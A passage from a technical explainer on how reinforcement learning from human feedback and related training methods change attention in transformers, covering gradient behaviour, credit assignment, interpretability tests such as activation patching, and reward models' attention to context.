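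SFT and DPO change only the factor in front. If SFT trains on the preferred answer, the factor is 1 − p, which is largest when the model almost never gives that answer. In reinforcement learning, the factor is p(1 − p), because the model must produce the answer before it can receive the reward. In DPO, the factor starts at β/2, no matter how unlikely the preferred answer is.

### An example with two tokens

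Suppose the prompt has two tokens, a useful one with a contribution of +2 and a misleading one with a contribution of −2. The table shows the effect of one step, applied directly to the scores with a learning rate of 1, from two starting points.

| | Equal attention | Useful token almost ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the useful token | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Average contribution, z | 0 | −1.96 |
| Probability of the preferred answer | 0.50 | 0.12 |
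| Gradient on the useful token's score | 0.25 | 0.0043 |
| Gradient on the misleading token's score | −0.25 | −0.0043 |
| Weight on the useful token after the step | 0.62 | 0.0101 |
| Probability of the preferred answer after the step | 0.62 | 0.12 |

The gradient is about 58 times smaller in the second case, mainly because the useful token's weight is 50 times smaller. The head would need more than 100 such steps to give the two tokens equal weight. SFT on the preferred answer would start with a gradient of 0.035, eight times as large as the one from the reward but still small.

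Training therefore favours routes already in use. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop that strengthens this tendency. A token with more attention weight receives larger updates to its value, which makes the value more useful, so the head gives the token still more weight.

In a real model, training changes the scores indirectly, by changing the matrices that compute queries and keys. In the first case, the gradient on the query is 0.25 times the difference between the two keys, divided by √dₖ, so the query moves towards the useful token's key and away from the misleading one's. The head uses the same matrices at every position and for every prompt, so this update also changes its attention weights in other texts.

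### Earning the same reward without changing attention

The reward also changes the values. If the weights stay fixed, the gradient on a contribution cᵢ is p(1 − p)aᵢ, or 0.125 for each token in the first case. This gradient is positive whether cᵢ is above or below the average, so the value of every token the head attends to moves towards the preferred answer, including that of the misleading token.

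Changing attention raised the preferred answer's probability to 0.62. Training could have reached the same probability by raising the useful token's contribution from 2 to 2.98, with both attention weights still at 0.50, or by having an MLP layer after the head add 0.49 to the preferred answer's score. All three changes give the same expected reward. They also have the same KL penalty, because it compares only output probabilities.

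When the head gives almost no attention to the useful token, changing the values may be easier than changing the attention scores. The gradient on the misleading token's contribution is then 0.107, 25 times the gradient on the useful token's score, although the comparison depends on how the model scales its parameters. Changing the values fails if the right answer varies with the useful token, because the misleading token carries no information about the useful one, so the head has to attend to the useful token.

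### Attention in a path-finding model

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, tracked attention during the training of a transformer with one layer and one head. The prompt gave a start node and a target node in a directed graph of 100 nodes, and the model had to write a path from one to the other, node by node. Choosing the next node depended on the current node, which was already in the model's residual stream, and the target, which only the attention head could supply.

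Wang and colleagues first trained the model on random-walk paths with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then continued from that checkpoint with either a policy gradient or Q-learning. Q-learning trains the model's output scores to predict the future reward of each possible next node.

| Training | Attention to the target node |
|---|---|
| SFT | Peaked quickly, then gradually declined, but remained dominant |
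| Policy gradient | Rose throughout training |
| Q-learning with feedback at each step | Rose throughout training, to more than 95% |

Wang and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the decline under SFT, as the model learned other ways to predict the paths it had memorised. Accuracy on new pairs of nodes also fell with longer SFT.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, with a reward of 1 for a correct path, 0 otherwise and no KL penalty, the policy gradient has the same loss as SFT on the correct paths the model has just sampled. Both methods therefore change attention by the same rule, and any difference in how much they focus or scatter it comes from their data. The policy gradient trained on new paths that the model kept finding, while SFT repeated a fixed set. Rising attention did not guarantee better answers. Without a KL penalty, the policy-gradient model ended up with a single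 path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall.

In one experiment, a model learned without any change in attention. Wang and colleagues fixed the attention head so that it attended only to the target node, then trained the model with Q-learning, and the scores of valid next nodes still rose. Their analysis of a simplified linear version shows that the feed-forward weights learn which nodes are neighbours and the value matrix learns which nodes lead to the target.

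### When attention learns later than the output

If all tokens make the same contribution, every cᵢ − z is zero and the scores have no gradient. The values or the later layers must produce different contributions before the scores can change. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, prove that this requirement can determine the order of learning. Their model has one head and a linear output layer, and must learn to recognise strings that contain a particular symbol, without being given the symbol.

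Training only attention or only the output layer fails for at least one target symbol. Taking one step on attention, starting from equal weights, and then fully training the output layer also fails for at least one. Training succeeds for every symbol when it takes one step on the output layer, then one large step on attention, and then trains the output layer further. When both parts were trained together on an alphabet of 50 symbols, the output weights separated first. Attention began to move at about step 31 and was almost fully on the target by step 127.

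Han and Ghoshdastidar tried the three-phase order on six tasks, and it matched ordinary joint training on five. The exception was a task with four heads in which strings had to contain both of two symbols. Joint training reached 99% accuracy there, the three-phase order 93% and training attention alone 94%. A possible reason is that the random output weights of some heads already favoured one of the symbols, so attention had a useful gradient from the start. A pretrained language model probably resembles this exception, because its values and later layers already distinguish between tokens, so attention can start to change with the first reward.

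Each of the two examples so far involves a single head or training on labels. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses two heads that learn from one reward at the end of an episode. An agent moves through a hidden tree in which each branching node has k branches, and it earns the reward only by reaching a particular leaf. One head looks up the branches the agent has already tried at its current node, and the other detects dead ends.

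On trees with one level of branches, the first head's attention matrix stays close to zero until the agent succeeds with a probability above 1 − 1/k. The agent can succeed this often because every branch it has tried starts from the same node, so equal attention to the whole history is enough to show which branches remain. The second head's attention starts to change earlier, although both heads train on the same reward.

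The agent still mostly fails on deeper trees, because it often doesn't go back up after exhausting a node's branches. Yang and colleagues then freeze the attention matrices of both heads and train only the first head's output weights on two-level trees. They prove that this training is enough for the agent to search deeper trees reliably.

These toy models have one or two heads in the main experiments, whereas even the GPT-2 model used in early RLHF work had hundreds. Several heads in a large model may copy the same information, and later layers can cancel a change in any of them. The theoretical models also start with equal attention, and a program checks their answers. The gradient rule still holds exactly in a large model, where the vector passed back from later layers determines each token's contribution. However, the order in which parts learn and how far attention concentrates may differ.

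### Credit assignment

The rule above gives the average gradient, but training has to estimate it from sampled responses that each receive one score. Working out which choices led to a reward is called the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves part of this problem by calculating how each prompt token affected the probability of each response token, but it can't determine which response tokens led to the score.

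Suppose a response consists of 300 independent choices between two equally likely options, and only one choice affects the reward. The reward is 1 or 0, so the advantage is 0.5 or −0.5. At a learning rate of 1, each response moves the score of every choice by 0.25. The move always favours the better option in the choice that matters, but its direction is random in the other 299. It is impossible to tell from one response which choice mattered, and a head that helped make an irrelevant choice gets an update just as large as one that helped make the decisive choice. Even after averaging over 299 responses, the random moves combined are typically as large as the useful one.

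The problem becomes much worse if every step has to be right, because a model that guesses 20 such choices gets them all right about once in a million attempts. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) study this case in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, using a model where only attention can learn. The prompt lists operations, and the model must apply them to a starting state in order. A frozen MLP layer can already apply each operation, so the attention head only has to find the right one at each step.

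When the only reward is for the correct final state, the head learns short sequences and puts nearly all its attention weight on the right operation. Beyond a critical length, the untrained model performs at chance, and the gradient on its attention shrinks exponentially as the sequence gets longer. SFT with feedback on every step teaches the same head to handle longer sequences, so the limit comes from the single score rather than from what the head can represent.

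Training on a mixture of sequence lengths can overcome this obstacle. Training on short sequences changes the attention matrix so that the model succeeds on slightly longer ones often enough to earn rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that progress is fairly steady when the lengths increase gradually. Large gaps between lengths cause long plateaus followed by sudden improvement. Experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths showed a similar pattern.

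The path-finding results also show that the algorithm matters. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only complete, correct paths, Q-learning fell to almost zero accuracy, while the policy gradient succeeded, starting from a model that could already find many paths. Q-learning worked when they checked every step.

RLHF also starts from a capable model, and its reward model can give partial credit to an imperfect answer. The gradient is therefore unlikely to be as flat as in the long sequences, but hundreds of response tokens still share one score. PPO's value function can give these tokens different advantages, while basic GRPO gives them all the same one. Even *Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026), which trains attention patterns directly, weights them by one advantage for the whole response. If an attention head that attends to "6-year-old" helps produce a simple explanation, the score for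 a single response combines that benefit with the effects of the answer's length, tone and accuracy. Separating these effects requires many responses that differ in these respects.

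## How can a change in attention be measured?

Researchers can run the same text through two checkpoints and compare which tokens the attention heads attend to. To find out whether the difference affects the model's answer, they have to change something inside the model, such as an attention pattern or a head's weights, and check whether the answer changes.

### Reading attention weights

*OI-Bench* (2026) injected an answer option into questions and compared attention maps from before and after DPO and PPO. After training, most heads in the deeper layers attended to the injected option about as much as before, or less. These maps can't show whether the change in attention made the models less likely to choose that option.

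Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks (an older design that reads a text word by word) with a single attention layer on top. If the weights explained the predictions, removing a heavily weighted word should change the output more than removing other words. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of removing it was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words identically. Different weights should also lead to different predictions, but for one negative review, Jain and Wallace could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

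Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights came from a separate search for each text rather than from a model trained to produce them. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't rule out the first. Attention was hardly needed on some of the datasets. On a news classification task, a network forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 with learned attention, so shuffling the weights could have made little difference there.

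In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, although this doesn't prove that the original network used them the same way. They also trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. Comparisons between checkpoints need a similar baseline.

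Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a trained model might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that most of the dispute concerned classifiers that, unlike transformers, have only one attention mechanism. In 2024, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* still found no definitive theoretical support for either side. A reasonable compromise is to treat attention as a partial explanation and test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) did this by removing the most attended sentences and checking whether the prediction changed.

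Transformers add a further difficulty, because a head with nothing useful to copy must still place its weight somewhere. Suppose that a head gives most of its weight to a marker at the start of the text, whose value vector is close to zero. In this invented case, the last three columns show how far each token moves the score of answer B:

| Token | Weight before training | Weight after | Effect at full weight | Contribution before | Contribution after |
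|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "B" | 0.08 | 0.14 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| All others | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attention map would look much the same after training because the start marker still has most of the weight, but the head's effect on the answer has grown by almost three quarters. Multiplying each weight by the effect of its value reveals this growth, although later layers may not use what the head has copied.

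### Causal tests on one prompt

Take the prompt "Is the capital of Australia (A) Canberra or (B) Sydney? I think it's B." Suppose that only one head reads the suggestion at the end and that the rest of the model lowers the score of B by 1 relative to A. The head gives a weight of a to the suggestion, which would raise the score of B by c at full weight. The rest of its attention goes to the question, which would lower it by 1. The probability of answering "Sydney" is then

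p = σ(−1 + ac − (1 − a))

Before training, a is 0.2 and c is 3, which gives a probability of 23%. After training, a is 0.5 and c is 5, which gives 73%. Without the suggestion, both checkpoints answer "Sydney" 12% of the time. The table shows what each test would do to the trained checkpoint.

| Intervention | Probability of "Sydney" |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Remove the head | 27% |
| Insert the head's output from the prompt without the suggestion | 12% |
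| Block the head's attention to the suggestion | 12% |
| Copy in the head's earlier query and output weights | 73% |
| Use the head's earlier attention pattern | 31% |

Researchers remove a head by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Here the probability falls to 27%, so the answer depends on the head. A smaller effect would be harder to interpret, because other heads can compensate. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how suggestions and similar cues change models' answers. In four of five models, removing the most effective single head they found had barely more effect than removing a random one, although removing groups of heads had large effects.

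**Activation patching** keeps the head but replaces its output. The researcher runs the prompt without the suggestion, saves the head's output at the last token and inserts it into the run with the suggestion. The head still contributes information from the question, so the probability falls further than when the head is removed. Gupta and colleagues report the share of changed answers that return to the correct option, and compare it with the share when they patch the same number of random heads.

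Patching can also compare two checkpoints on the same prompt. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) inserted activations from fine-tuned models into the original model to find which step had improved. This works only if the receiving model can use the other model's activations. *Representational Inertia* (2026) tests this by inserting a base model's activations into its fine-tuned version. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) separates the stages of processing by testing whether a base model shows the tuned behaviour when the tuned model has processed the prompt. None of these tests alone can show that training changed the patched component, because that component may only be passing on a change from an earlier layer.

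Researchers can **block attention** to chosen tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The head then gives all its weight to the question. In the example, this has the same effect as activation patching, but in a real model another token's representation may already contain information from the suggestion. Gupta and colleagues encountered this when users challenged a correct answer. Blocking Llama-3.1-8B's attention to the challenge lowered the rate of retractions only from 33% to 30%. The rate fell to zero when they also blocked attention to the assistant's reply to the challenge.

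Blocking attention to the text in every layer is close to deleting the text, so the test does little to show where the model uses it. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the test in six layers chosen in advance and compared the results with those from random sets of six layers. They also used a milder version that adds log λ to a token's attention score, which multiplies the token's weight by λ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

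**Copying weights** shows whether a change lies in the head's own parameters. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy a head's query and output matrices from one checkpoint to another and keep the prompt fixed. They leave out the key and value matrices because several heads may share them. If training changed only earlier layers in the Sydney example, the head would compute a different query and copy different information because its input had changed. Restoring its old matrices would then have no effect, although patching its output would have a large one.

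If copying weights doesn't change a model's behaviour, the experiment needs a positive control to show that copying can change behaviour in that set-up. Gupta and colleagues found that copying individual heads barely changed behaviour, but copying early layers could. Single heads can matter in other cases. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) copied all four matrices of one head from a later pretraining checkpoint into an earlier one that performed below chance. This closed between 35% and 68% of the performance gap, depending on model size.

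### The attention-pattern swap

An attention-pattern swap isolates a change in where heads attend. The researcher runs one checkpoint on a prompt and saves its attention patterns, then runs a second checkpoint on the same prompt with those patterns in a chosen set of layers. Everything else, including the values, comes from the second checkpoint. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) did this for one head at a time, while Gupta and colleagues swapped all the heads in six layers.

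To measure the result, let S be the amount by which the suggestion raises the probability of "Sydney". The fraction of the behavioural difference that the swap moves is

M = (S of the receiving checkpoint − S after the swap) / (S of the receiving checkpoint − S of the other checkpoint)

M is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the receiving checkpoint reaches the other's level. In the example, S is 0.11 before training and 0.61 after. Giving the trained checkpoint its earlier attention pattern reduces S to 0.19, so M is 0.84. Giving the earlier checkpoint the trained pattern raises S to 0.38, so M is 0.54. M is lower here because the new pattern has less effect with the old values. Giving the earlier checkpoint the new values but keeping its own pattern would close 0.16 of the gap in S. The shares for patterns and values add up to 0.70 rather than 1 because each change strengthens the other's effect.

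M therefore isn't a percentage of everything that training changed. It also doesn't locate the changed parameters, since a new attention pattern may come from an MLP layer that altered the queries. Swapping queries and keys separately can show which of the two matters, but the changes in them may still come from earlier layers.

A swap could also change the answer by disturbing the model. Gupta and colleagues checked that a checkpoint given its own patterns produced the same scores, that questions without a suggestion kept their correct answers, and that swaps in random layers had smaller effects. Some of their first random sets included a layer with an important head and moved much of the difference, so they ran new controls that excluded it. M also becomes unstable when the checkpoints behave almost alike. In a related experiment that scaled attention, S differed by only about 0.06, and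 one estimate of M was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.52.

### Reading the residual stream

To find changes in what a head copies, researchers examine the residual stream or the head's output.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from one of these vectors. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied whether models follow evidence in the prompt when it contradicts what they have memorised. Their probe ranked a random positive case above a random negative one about 82% of the time. A flexible probe might learn almost any labels, so they also measured selectivity by comparing their probe's performance with that of a similar probe trained on arbitrary labels.

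A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Gupta and Gupta therefore also added to the residual stream a direction associated with following the prompt and measured the effect on answers, using random directions of the same length as a control. They fixed the set of test questions before intervening, because an intervention can change which questions a model appears to know. In their audit, not fixing the set changed one estimate by a factor of four.

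Researchers train a probe to detect a property they have chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features without labels. It approximates each vector as a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a number that shows how active the feature is. Researchers then interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. This interpretation is tentative until they test it with an intervention. The approximation also leaves an error, which may contain the information that matters.

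Autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints may divide the same information into different features. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for both checkpoints. Each feature has one activation on a text but a separate direction for each checkpoint. If the direction has almost no length in one checkpoint, the feature appears to be specific to the other. The training penalty that keeps few features active can also make a shared feature look specific to one checkpoint, so the result needs to be checked against the original activations. None of these tools shows by itself whether an attention head or an MLP layer caused a change in the residual stream.

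### Why a head attends to a token

Anthropic researchers have used features to explain attention scores. The method of Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, starts from the fact that a score multiplies a query by a key. If each residual-stream vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ wᵢⱼ

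Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the activations of features at the current and the earlier token, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly the head's query and key matrices connect those features. The full formula also contains bias and error terms. In the Sydney example, a feature for "an answer comes next" might interact with one for "someone's opinion". Training that doubled the first feature's activation would double the term for this pair without changing the head's matrices.

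Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The relevant heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of these heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. They suspect that later heads compensate for the change when they are not frozen.

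The method measures each head's contribution by multiplying the head's attention weight by the effect of its values on a later feature. It explains the attention scores better than it explains the final attention pattern, which also depends on the scores of competing tokens. Researchers still have to find the effects of this competition by hand.

Individual heads may also be the wrong units to study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report evidence for attention superposition, in which a model spreads one attention feature over several heads. They trained a replacement for an attention layer and let each feature in the replacement combine patterns from several heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. In a separate experiment, they found features that extended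 across two layers. They describe these results as preliminary.

If training slightly changes a feature in every head that carries it, the effect in any single head may be too small to be convincing. Swapping whole layers can capture the combined change, but the result also includes the effects of everything else those heads do.

### Traps in comparing a base model with a tuned model

Many base models can hardly answer questions in chat format. Four of the six that Gupta and colleagues tested were right only 11% to 16% of the time, even without a misleading suggestion. A model that starts with the wrong answer can't switch away from the right one, so the base models seemed resistant to suggestions. A fairer comparison gives the base and tuned versions the same plain text and counts only questions that both answer correctly without the suggestion. In three of the four models where tuning had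 seemed to increase suggestibility, the increase then disappeared or reversed.

The two models also tend to write different responses. If a tuned model writes a longer answer, its later tokens have more text to attend to, and its average attention to the prompt may fall even if no head has changed. Researchers should therefore run both models on the same fixed text. A response written by one model may be unusual for the other, so it helps to repeat the comparison with responses from each.

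A model may attend to an answer because it has chosen it. Kamath and colleagues found that Haiku marked the right option in a multiple-choice question with a "correct answer" feature, which caused the heads that produced the answer to attend to that option. Gupta and colleagues measured how often heads attended most to the letter of a particular wrong option when the prompt contained no suggestion. The rate was 22% to 47% when the model chose that option but only 4% when it answered correctly. Measurements without the suggestion provide a baseline, but only an intervention can show whether attention affects the choice.

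The important components can change during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models and repeatedly measured how much each connection between components affected the output. These effects changed much more in attention than in MLP layers. Researchers therefore need to search for important heads again in each checkpoint. Chen and colleagues also repeated the search on different random samples of the data, which helps to distinguish real changes from those caused by an unstable search method.

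Prakash and colleagues show that searching only the original model can miss heads that matter after fine-tuning. They found 72 heads that allowed the original Llama-7B to track which object was in which box. The same heads retained 88% to 97% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions when the outputs of all other heads were replaced by averages. But when they searched again in the two versions trained on arithmetic, they found 175 heads, including almost all of the original 72.

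Even a large overlap might only mean that the search finds heads that matter for every task. Gupta and Gupta tested this by removing the heads they had found for conflicts between the prompt and memory. The score gap between the two answers fell by 6.76 on that task but by only 0.35 on a similar task that required recall from memory.

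## What part can attention play in the reward?

The reward model in RLHF is usually also a transformer, so its attention heads carry information from the prompt to the score. If the score hardly depends on the prompt, training on it does little to make the policy use the prompt. Developers can also make attention part of the training signal, for example by dividing a reward among tokens according to the reward model's attention.

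### How much of the prompt reaches the score

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B on Anthropic's human comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. Its input was a start marker, the context (the user's latest request and any earlier conversation), an end marker, the response and a second end marker. The model computed the score from the vector at the last marker. The table gives the average share of attention that went to each part of the input in some layers. Because of rounding, some rows do not add up to 100%.

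| Layers | Start marker and first end marker | Context | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 66% | 22% | 13% |
| 5–8 | 89% | 5% | 6% |
| 17–20 | 81% | 13% | 7% |
| 25–28 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Dou and colleagues interpret these shares as neglect of the context, but the shares alone don't establish this. Heads with nothing useful to copy tend to put their weight on markers. The first end marker also comes after the context, so earlier layers may already have copied information from the context into it. In most layers, the context got at least as much attention as the response, although it was probably longer.

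Removing text is a better test. Dou and colleagues deleted increasing amounts of the context, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the reward model still ranked a pair of responses as people had. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full context, 68.5% without the first 90% of it and 61.8% without the first 97%. Since guessing would give 50%, deleting the first 90% reduced the model's advantage over chance by only about a sixth. Some of this is to be expected, because the segments that GPT-4o marked as important for judging the responses tended to be near the end, where the latest request is.

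The clearest evidence comes from changing the context. In one dataset, the same two responses appear in two scenarios, and the response that is better in one scenario is worse in the other. The reward model failed to change its choice in 81% of cases. In an example that Dou and colleagues wrote by hand, a reply about meal preparation scored 3.06 when the user asked for tips on switching to a plant-based diet. When they changed the conversation so that the user asked how to reduce their environmental impact, the same reply scored 2.91.

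Dou and colleagues also report that the reward model attended more to the context when it judged correctly. However, the attention shares they plot for the ten segments of the context add up to about one for both correct and incorrect judgements, so the plot shows where in the context the attention fell but not how much attention the context received in total.

### Training the reward model's attention

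The proposed remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms to the reward model's loss. Another language model first marks the relevant segments of long contexts. Let Z be the average query-key score between the last marker and the tokens in those segments, and let J measure how unevenly the scores are spread over those tokens. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

−log σ(r_w − r_l) − (β/2)(Z_w + Z_l) + (γ/2)(J_w + J_l)

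β and γ are the weights of the new terms, set to 0.5 and 0.2 in the experiments. Training thus raises attention to the relevant text and spreads it out. In the diet example, the new reward model scored the reply 2.89 in the original conversation and 1.57 in the changed one.

Dou and colleagues then trained policies with PPO against each reward model, and GPT-4o compared the responses to 100 prompts per task. The policy trained with AttnRM won 36 comparisons to 20 on harmlessness, 38 to 22 on helpfulness, and 62 to 29 on summarisation, with the rest tied. The margin was largest on summarisation, where the quality of a response depends most directly on the text before it. On four sets of unfamiliar preference data, the reward model's average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7%, while averaging the weights of several reward models gave 60.1%.

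GPT-4o both marked the relevant segments and judged the results, which could have favoured the method. But when a small Llama model did the marking, the win rate on familiar prompts was almost the same (62.6% against 63.8%, excluding ties). The comparisons cover only the policies' responses, so they don't show whether the policies attended more to their prompts.

Zang (August 2025) calls the problem "attention hacking" in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*. The accuracy of a similar reward model stayed stable until about 80% of the input was removed. When the model judged wrongly, attention rose abruptly towards the end of the sequence. Zang blames the design of reward models, in which each token can attend only to earlier tokens and the model processes the two responses in a pair separately. The first part of this explanation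 is doubtful, because the final marker can attend to the whole sequence.

Zang's remedy uses a much smaller model, DeBERTa, as a teacher that reads both responses together, with every token able to attend to every other. The reward model simulates similar attention maps from its own queries and keys, and an extra loss pulls them towards the teacher's. Excluding ties, PPO against the resulting reward model won 61% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on helpfulness, 66% on harmlessness and 62% on summarisation. Average accuracy on six tasks from two reward-model benchmarks rose from 64.8% to 68.1%. The reward model does not use the simulated maps when it scores a response, so the extra loss affects its real attention only by changing the queries and keys from which both are computed. The loss could therefore have helped in some way other than correcting where the model attends.

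Biases in reward models may come from the data as much as from the architecture. *DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to preference data in which the preferred response depends little on the context. If one response is better whatever the user asked, a reward model can learn to recognise it without using the request.

### What else reward models respond to

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) adapts interpretability tools to reward models. A reward model's last step is a dot product between a fixed vector and the final residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, the score splits exactly into a contribution from each attention and MLP layer. In two open reward models with 32 layers, Skywork and ArmoRM, the last MLP layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 response pairs.

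Swapping activations between the preferred and the rejected response gave different results. For one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last MLP layer contributed 5.60 points, but swapping its output had almost no effect, while swapping the first MLP layer's output changed the score by 30.31. For a pair that tested correctness, three attention layers in the first half of the model had the largest effects. The last MLP layers may therefore produce most of the score while depending on information that attention heads moved much earlier. However, Nadaf ran the swaps on only one pair per category. The large effect of swapping the first layers is also unsurprising, because it replaces much of the model's information about the response's words.

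Nadaf also added directions for six concepts to the residual stream. In Skywork, one unit of the "agreement" direction raised the score by 1.00, more than any other concept. But "confidence" raised it by 0.77 and "hedging" by 0.71. Since those two are nearly opposites, the directions may share something besides the concepts they are named after. In a separate test with two pairs of responses, both reward models gave the sycophantic response a lower score. The agreement result is therefore weak evidence about what these models reward.

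In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict the feedback that a tuned policy's activations imply, then compared the predictions with the true feedback. In one task, the reward came from a list of words that people had rated from very negative to very positive. If the list rates "precious" as positive but the activations imply a negative rating, the policy has learned something other than the reward. The researchers read activations from only the five MLP layers whose parameters had changed most, so their method can't show what happened to attention.

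### Dividing the score among tokens

Plain RLHF gives the whole score to the last token of the response. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead use the reward model's attention to divide it among the tokens. Their method, Attention Based Credit, has four steps:

1. The reward model scores the finished response as usual. Call the score R.
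2. The algorithm reads the last layer's attention at the position where the model computes the score, averaged over heads.
3. It rescales the weights on the response tokens so that they sum to one.
4. Each token receives its weight times βR, and the last token also receives (1 − β)R.

This invented example has a score of 2:

| Token | Weight | Plain RLHF | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
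| landed | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| safely | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| today | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The total is always 2, because the weights sum to one. Every response keeps its total reward, so every policy keeps its expected reward and the best policy stays the same. This holds even if the weights are a poor guide to which tokens mattered. Chan and colleagues prove it using a standard result on reward shaping, that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if each one equals the change in some quantity that depends only on the current state. Here the quantity is R times the total attention weight of the tokens so far.

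In practice the guarantee is weaker, because R and the weights depend on tokens the policy has not yet written. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards. Suppose the same opening can end with either of two words. The better word brings the score to 2 and gets a tenth of the attention, so its own reward is 0.2. The worse word brings the score to 1 and gets half of the attention, so its reward is 0.5, and PPO would favour it. With β = 0.5, the rewards are 1.10 for the better word and 0.75 for the worse one, so PPO would favour the better word. The proof doesn't cover this case, since it treats the rest of a response as determined by the text so far.

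Chan and colleagues compared their method with plain RLHF and with a version that divides the score equally. The table shows the average reward during training:

| Task | Plain RLHF | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue (7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

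On film reviews, the attention shares clearly helped, and training reached plain RLHF's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. On dialogue, equal shares gave 86% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward out rather than from attention. An AI judge preferred the responses of the dialogue model trained with attention shares to those of plain RLHF 69% of the time, but Chan and colleagues report no such comparison with equal shares. When they forced the film reviews to be long, plain RLHF became unstable, but every version that spread the reward stayed stable.

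Attention weights are never negative, so every token gets a reward with the same sign. If a response contains a good explanation and a serious mistake, and the reward model attends to both, then both are rewarded or both are penalized.

*VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own attention to divide credit among response tokens in RLVR on images. It feeds the known correct answer to a frozen copy of the policy and records where in the image that copy attends. Response tokens with a similar attention pattern get more credit, and the adjustments average zero over each response. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 73.50 on six image tasks with this method, compared with 70.97 with GRPO. The method needs a known correct answer, which an open-ended request, such as one to explain the moon landing, doesn't have.

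### Attention as the policy

The methods for dividing credit leave the policy's attention free to change in any way that earns reward. *Reinforced Attention Learning* instead adds a term for attention to the GRPO loss:

loss = GRPO loss + λ E[ A · D(p, p_old) ]

For each response token, p is the last layer's attention to all earlier tokens, averaged over heads, and p_old is the same distribution in the model that wrote the response. A is the advantage of the whole response, and λ sets the weight of the new term. D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. Minimising the loss moves p towards p_old if the response was better than average and away from p_old if it was worse.

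Suppose a token originally gave two earlier tokens equal attention weight, and updates have since moved the weights to 0.7 and 0.3. With an advantage of 1, the gradient on the first earlier token's score is 0.046, so a training step lowers that score and moves the weights back towards equality. With an advantage of −1, the step moves the weights further apart. If the current and old patterns are identical, the gradient is zero whatever the advantage, because the divergence is at its minimum.

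The attention term has no effect until something else, such as the GRPO loss, has moved the attention, whereas an ordinary policy gradient starts changing the policy at the first update. Once the attention has moved, the term undoes the movement on good responses and amplifies it on bad ones. It never indicates which attention patterns would be better, so it may do more to limit drift than to find good patterns.

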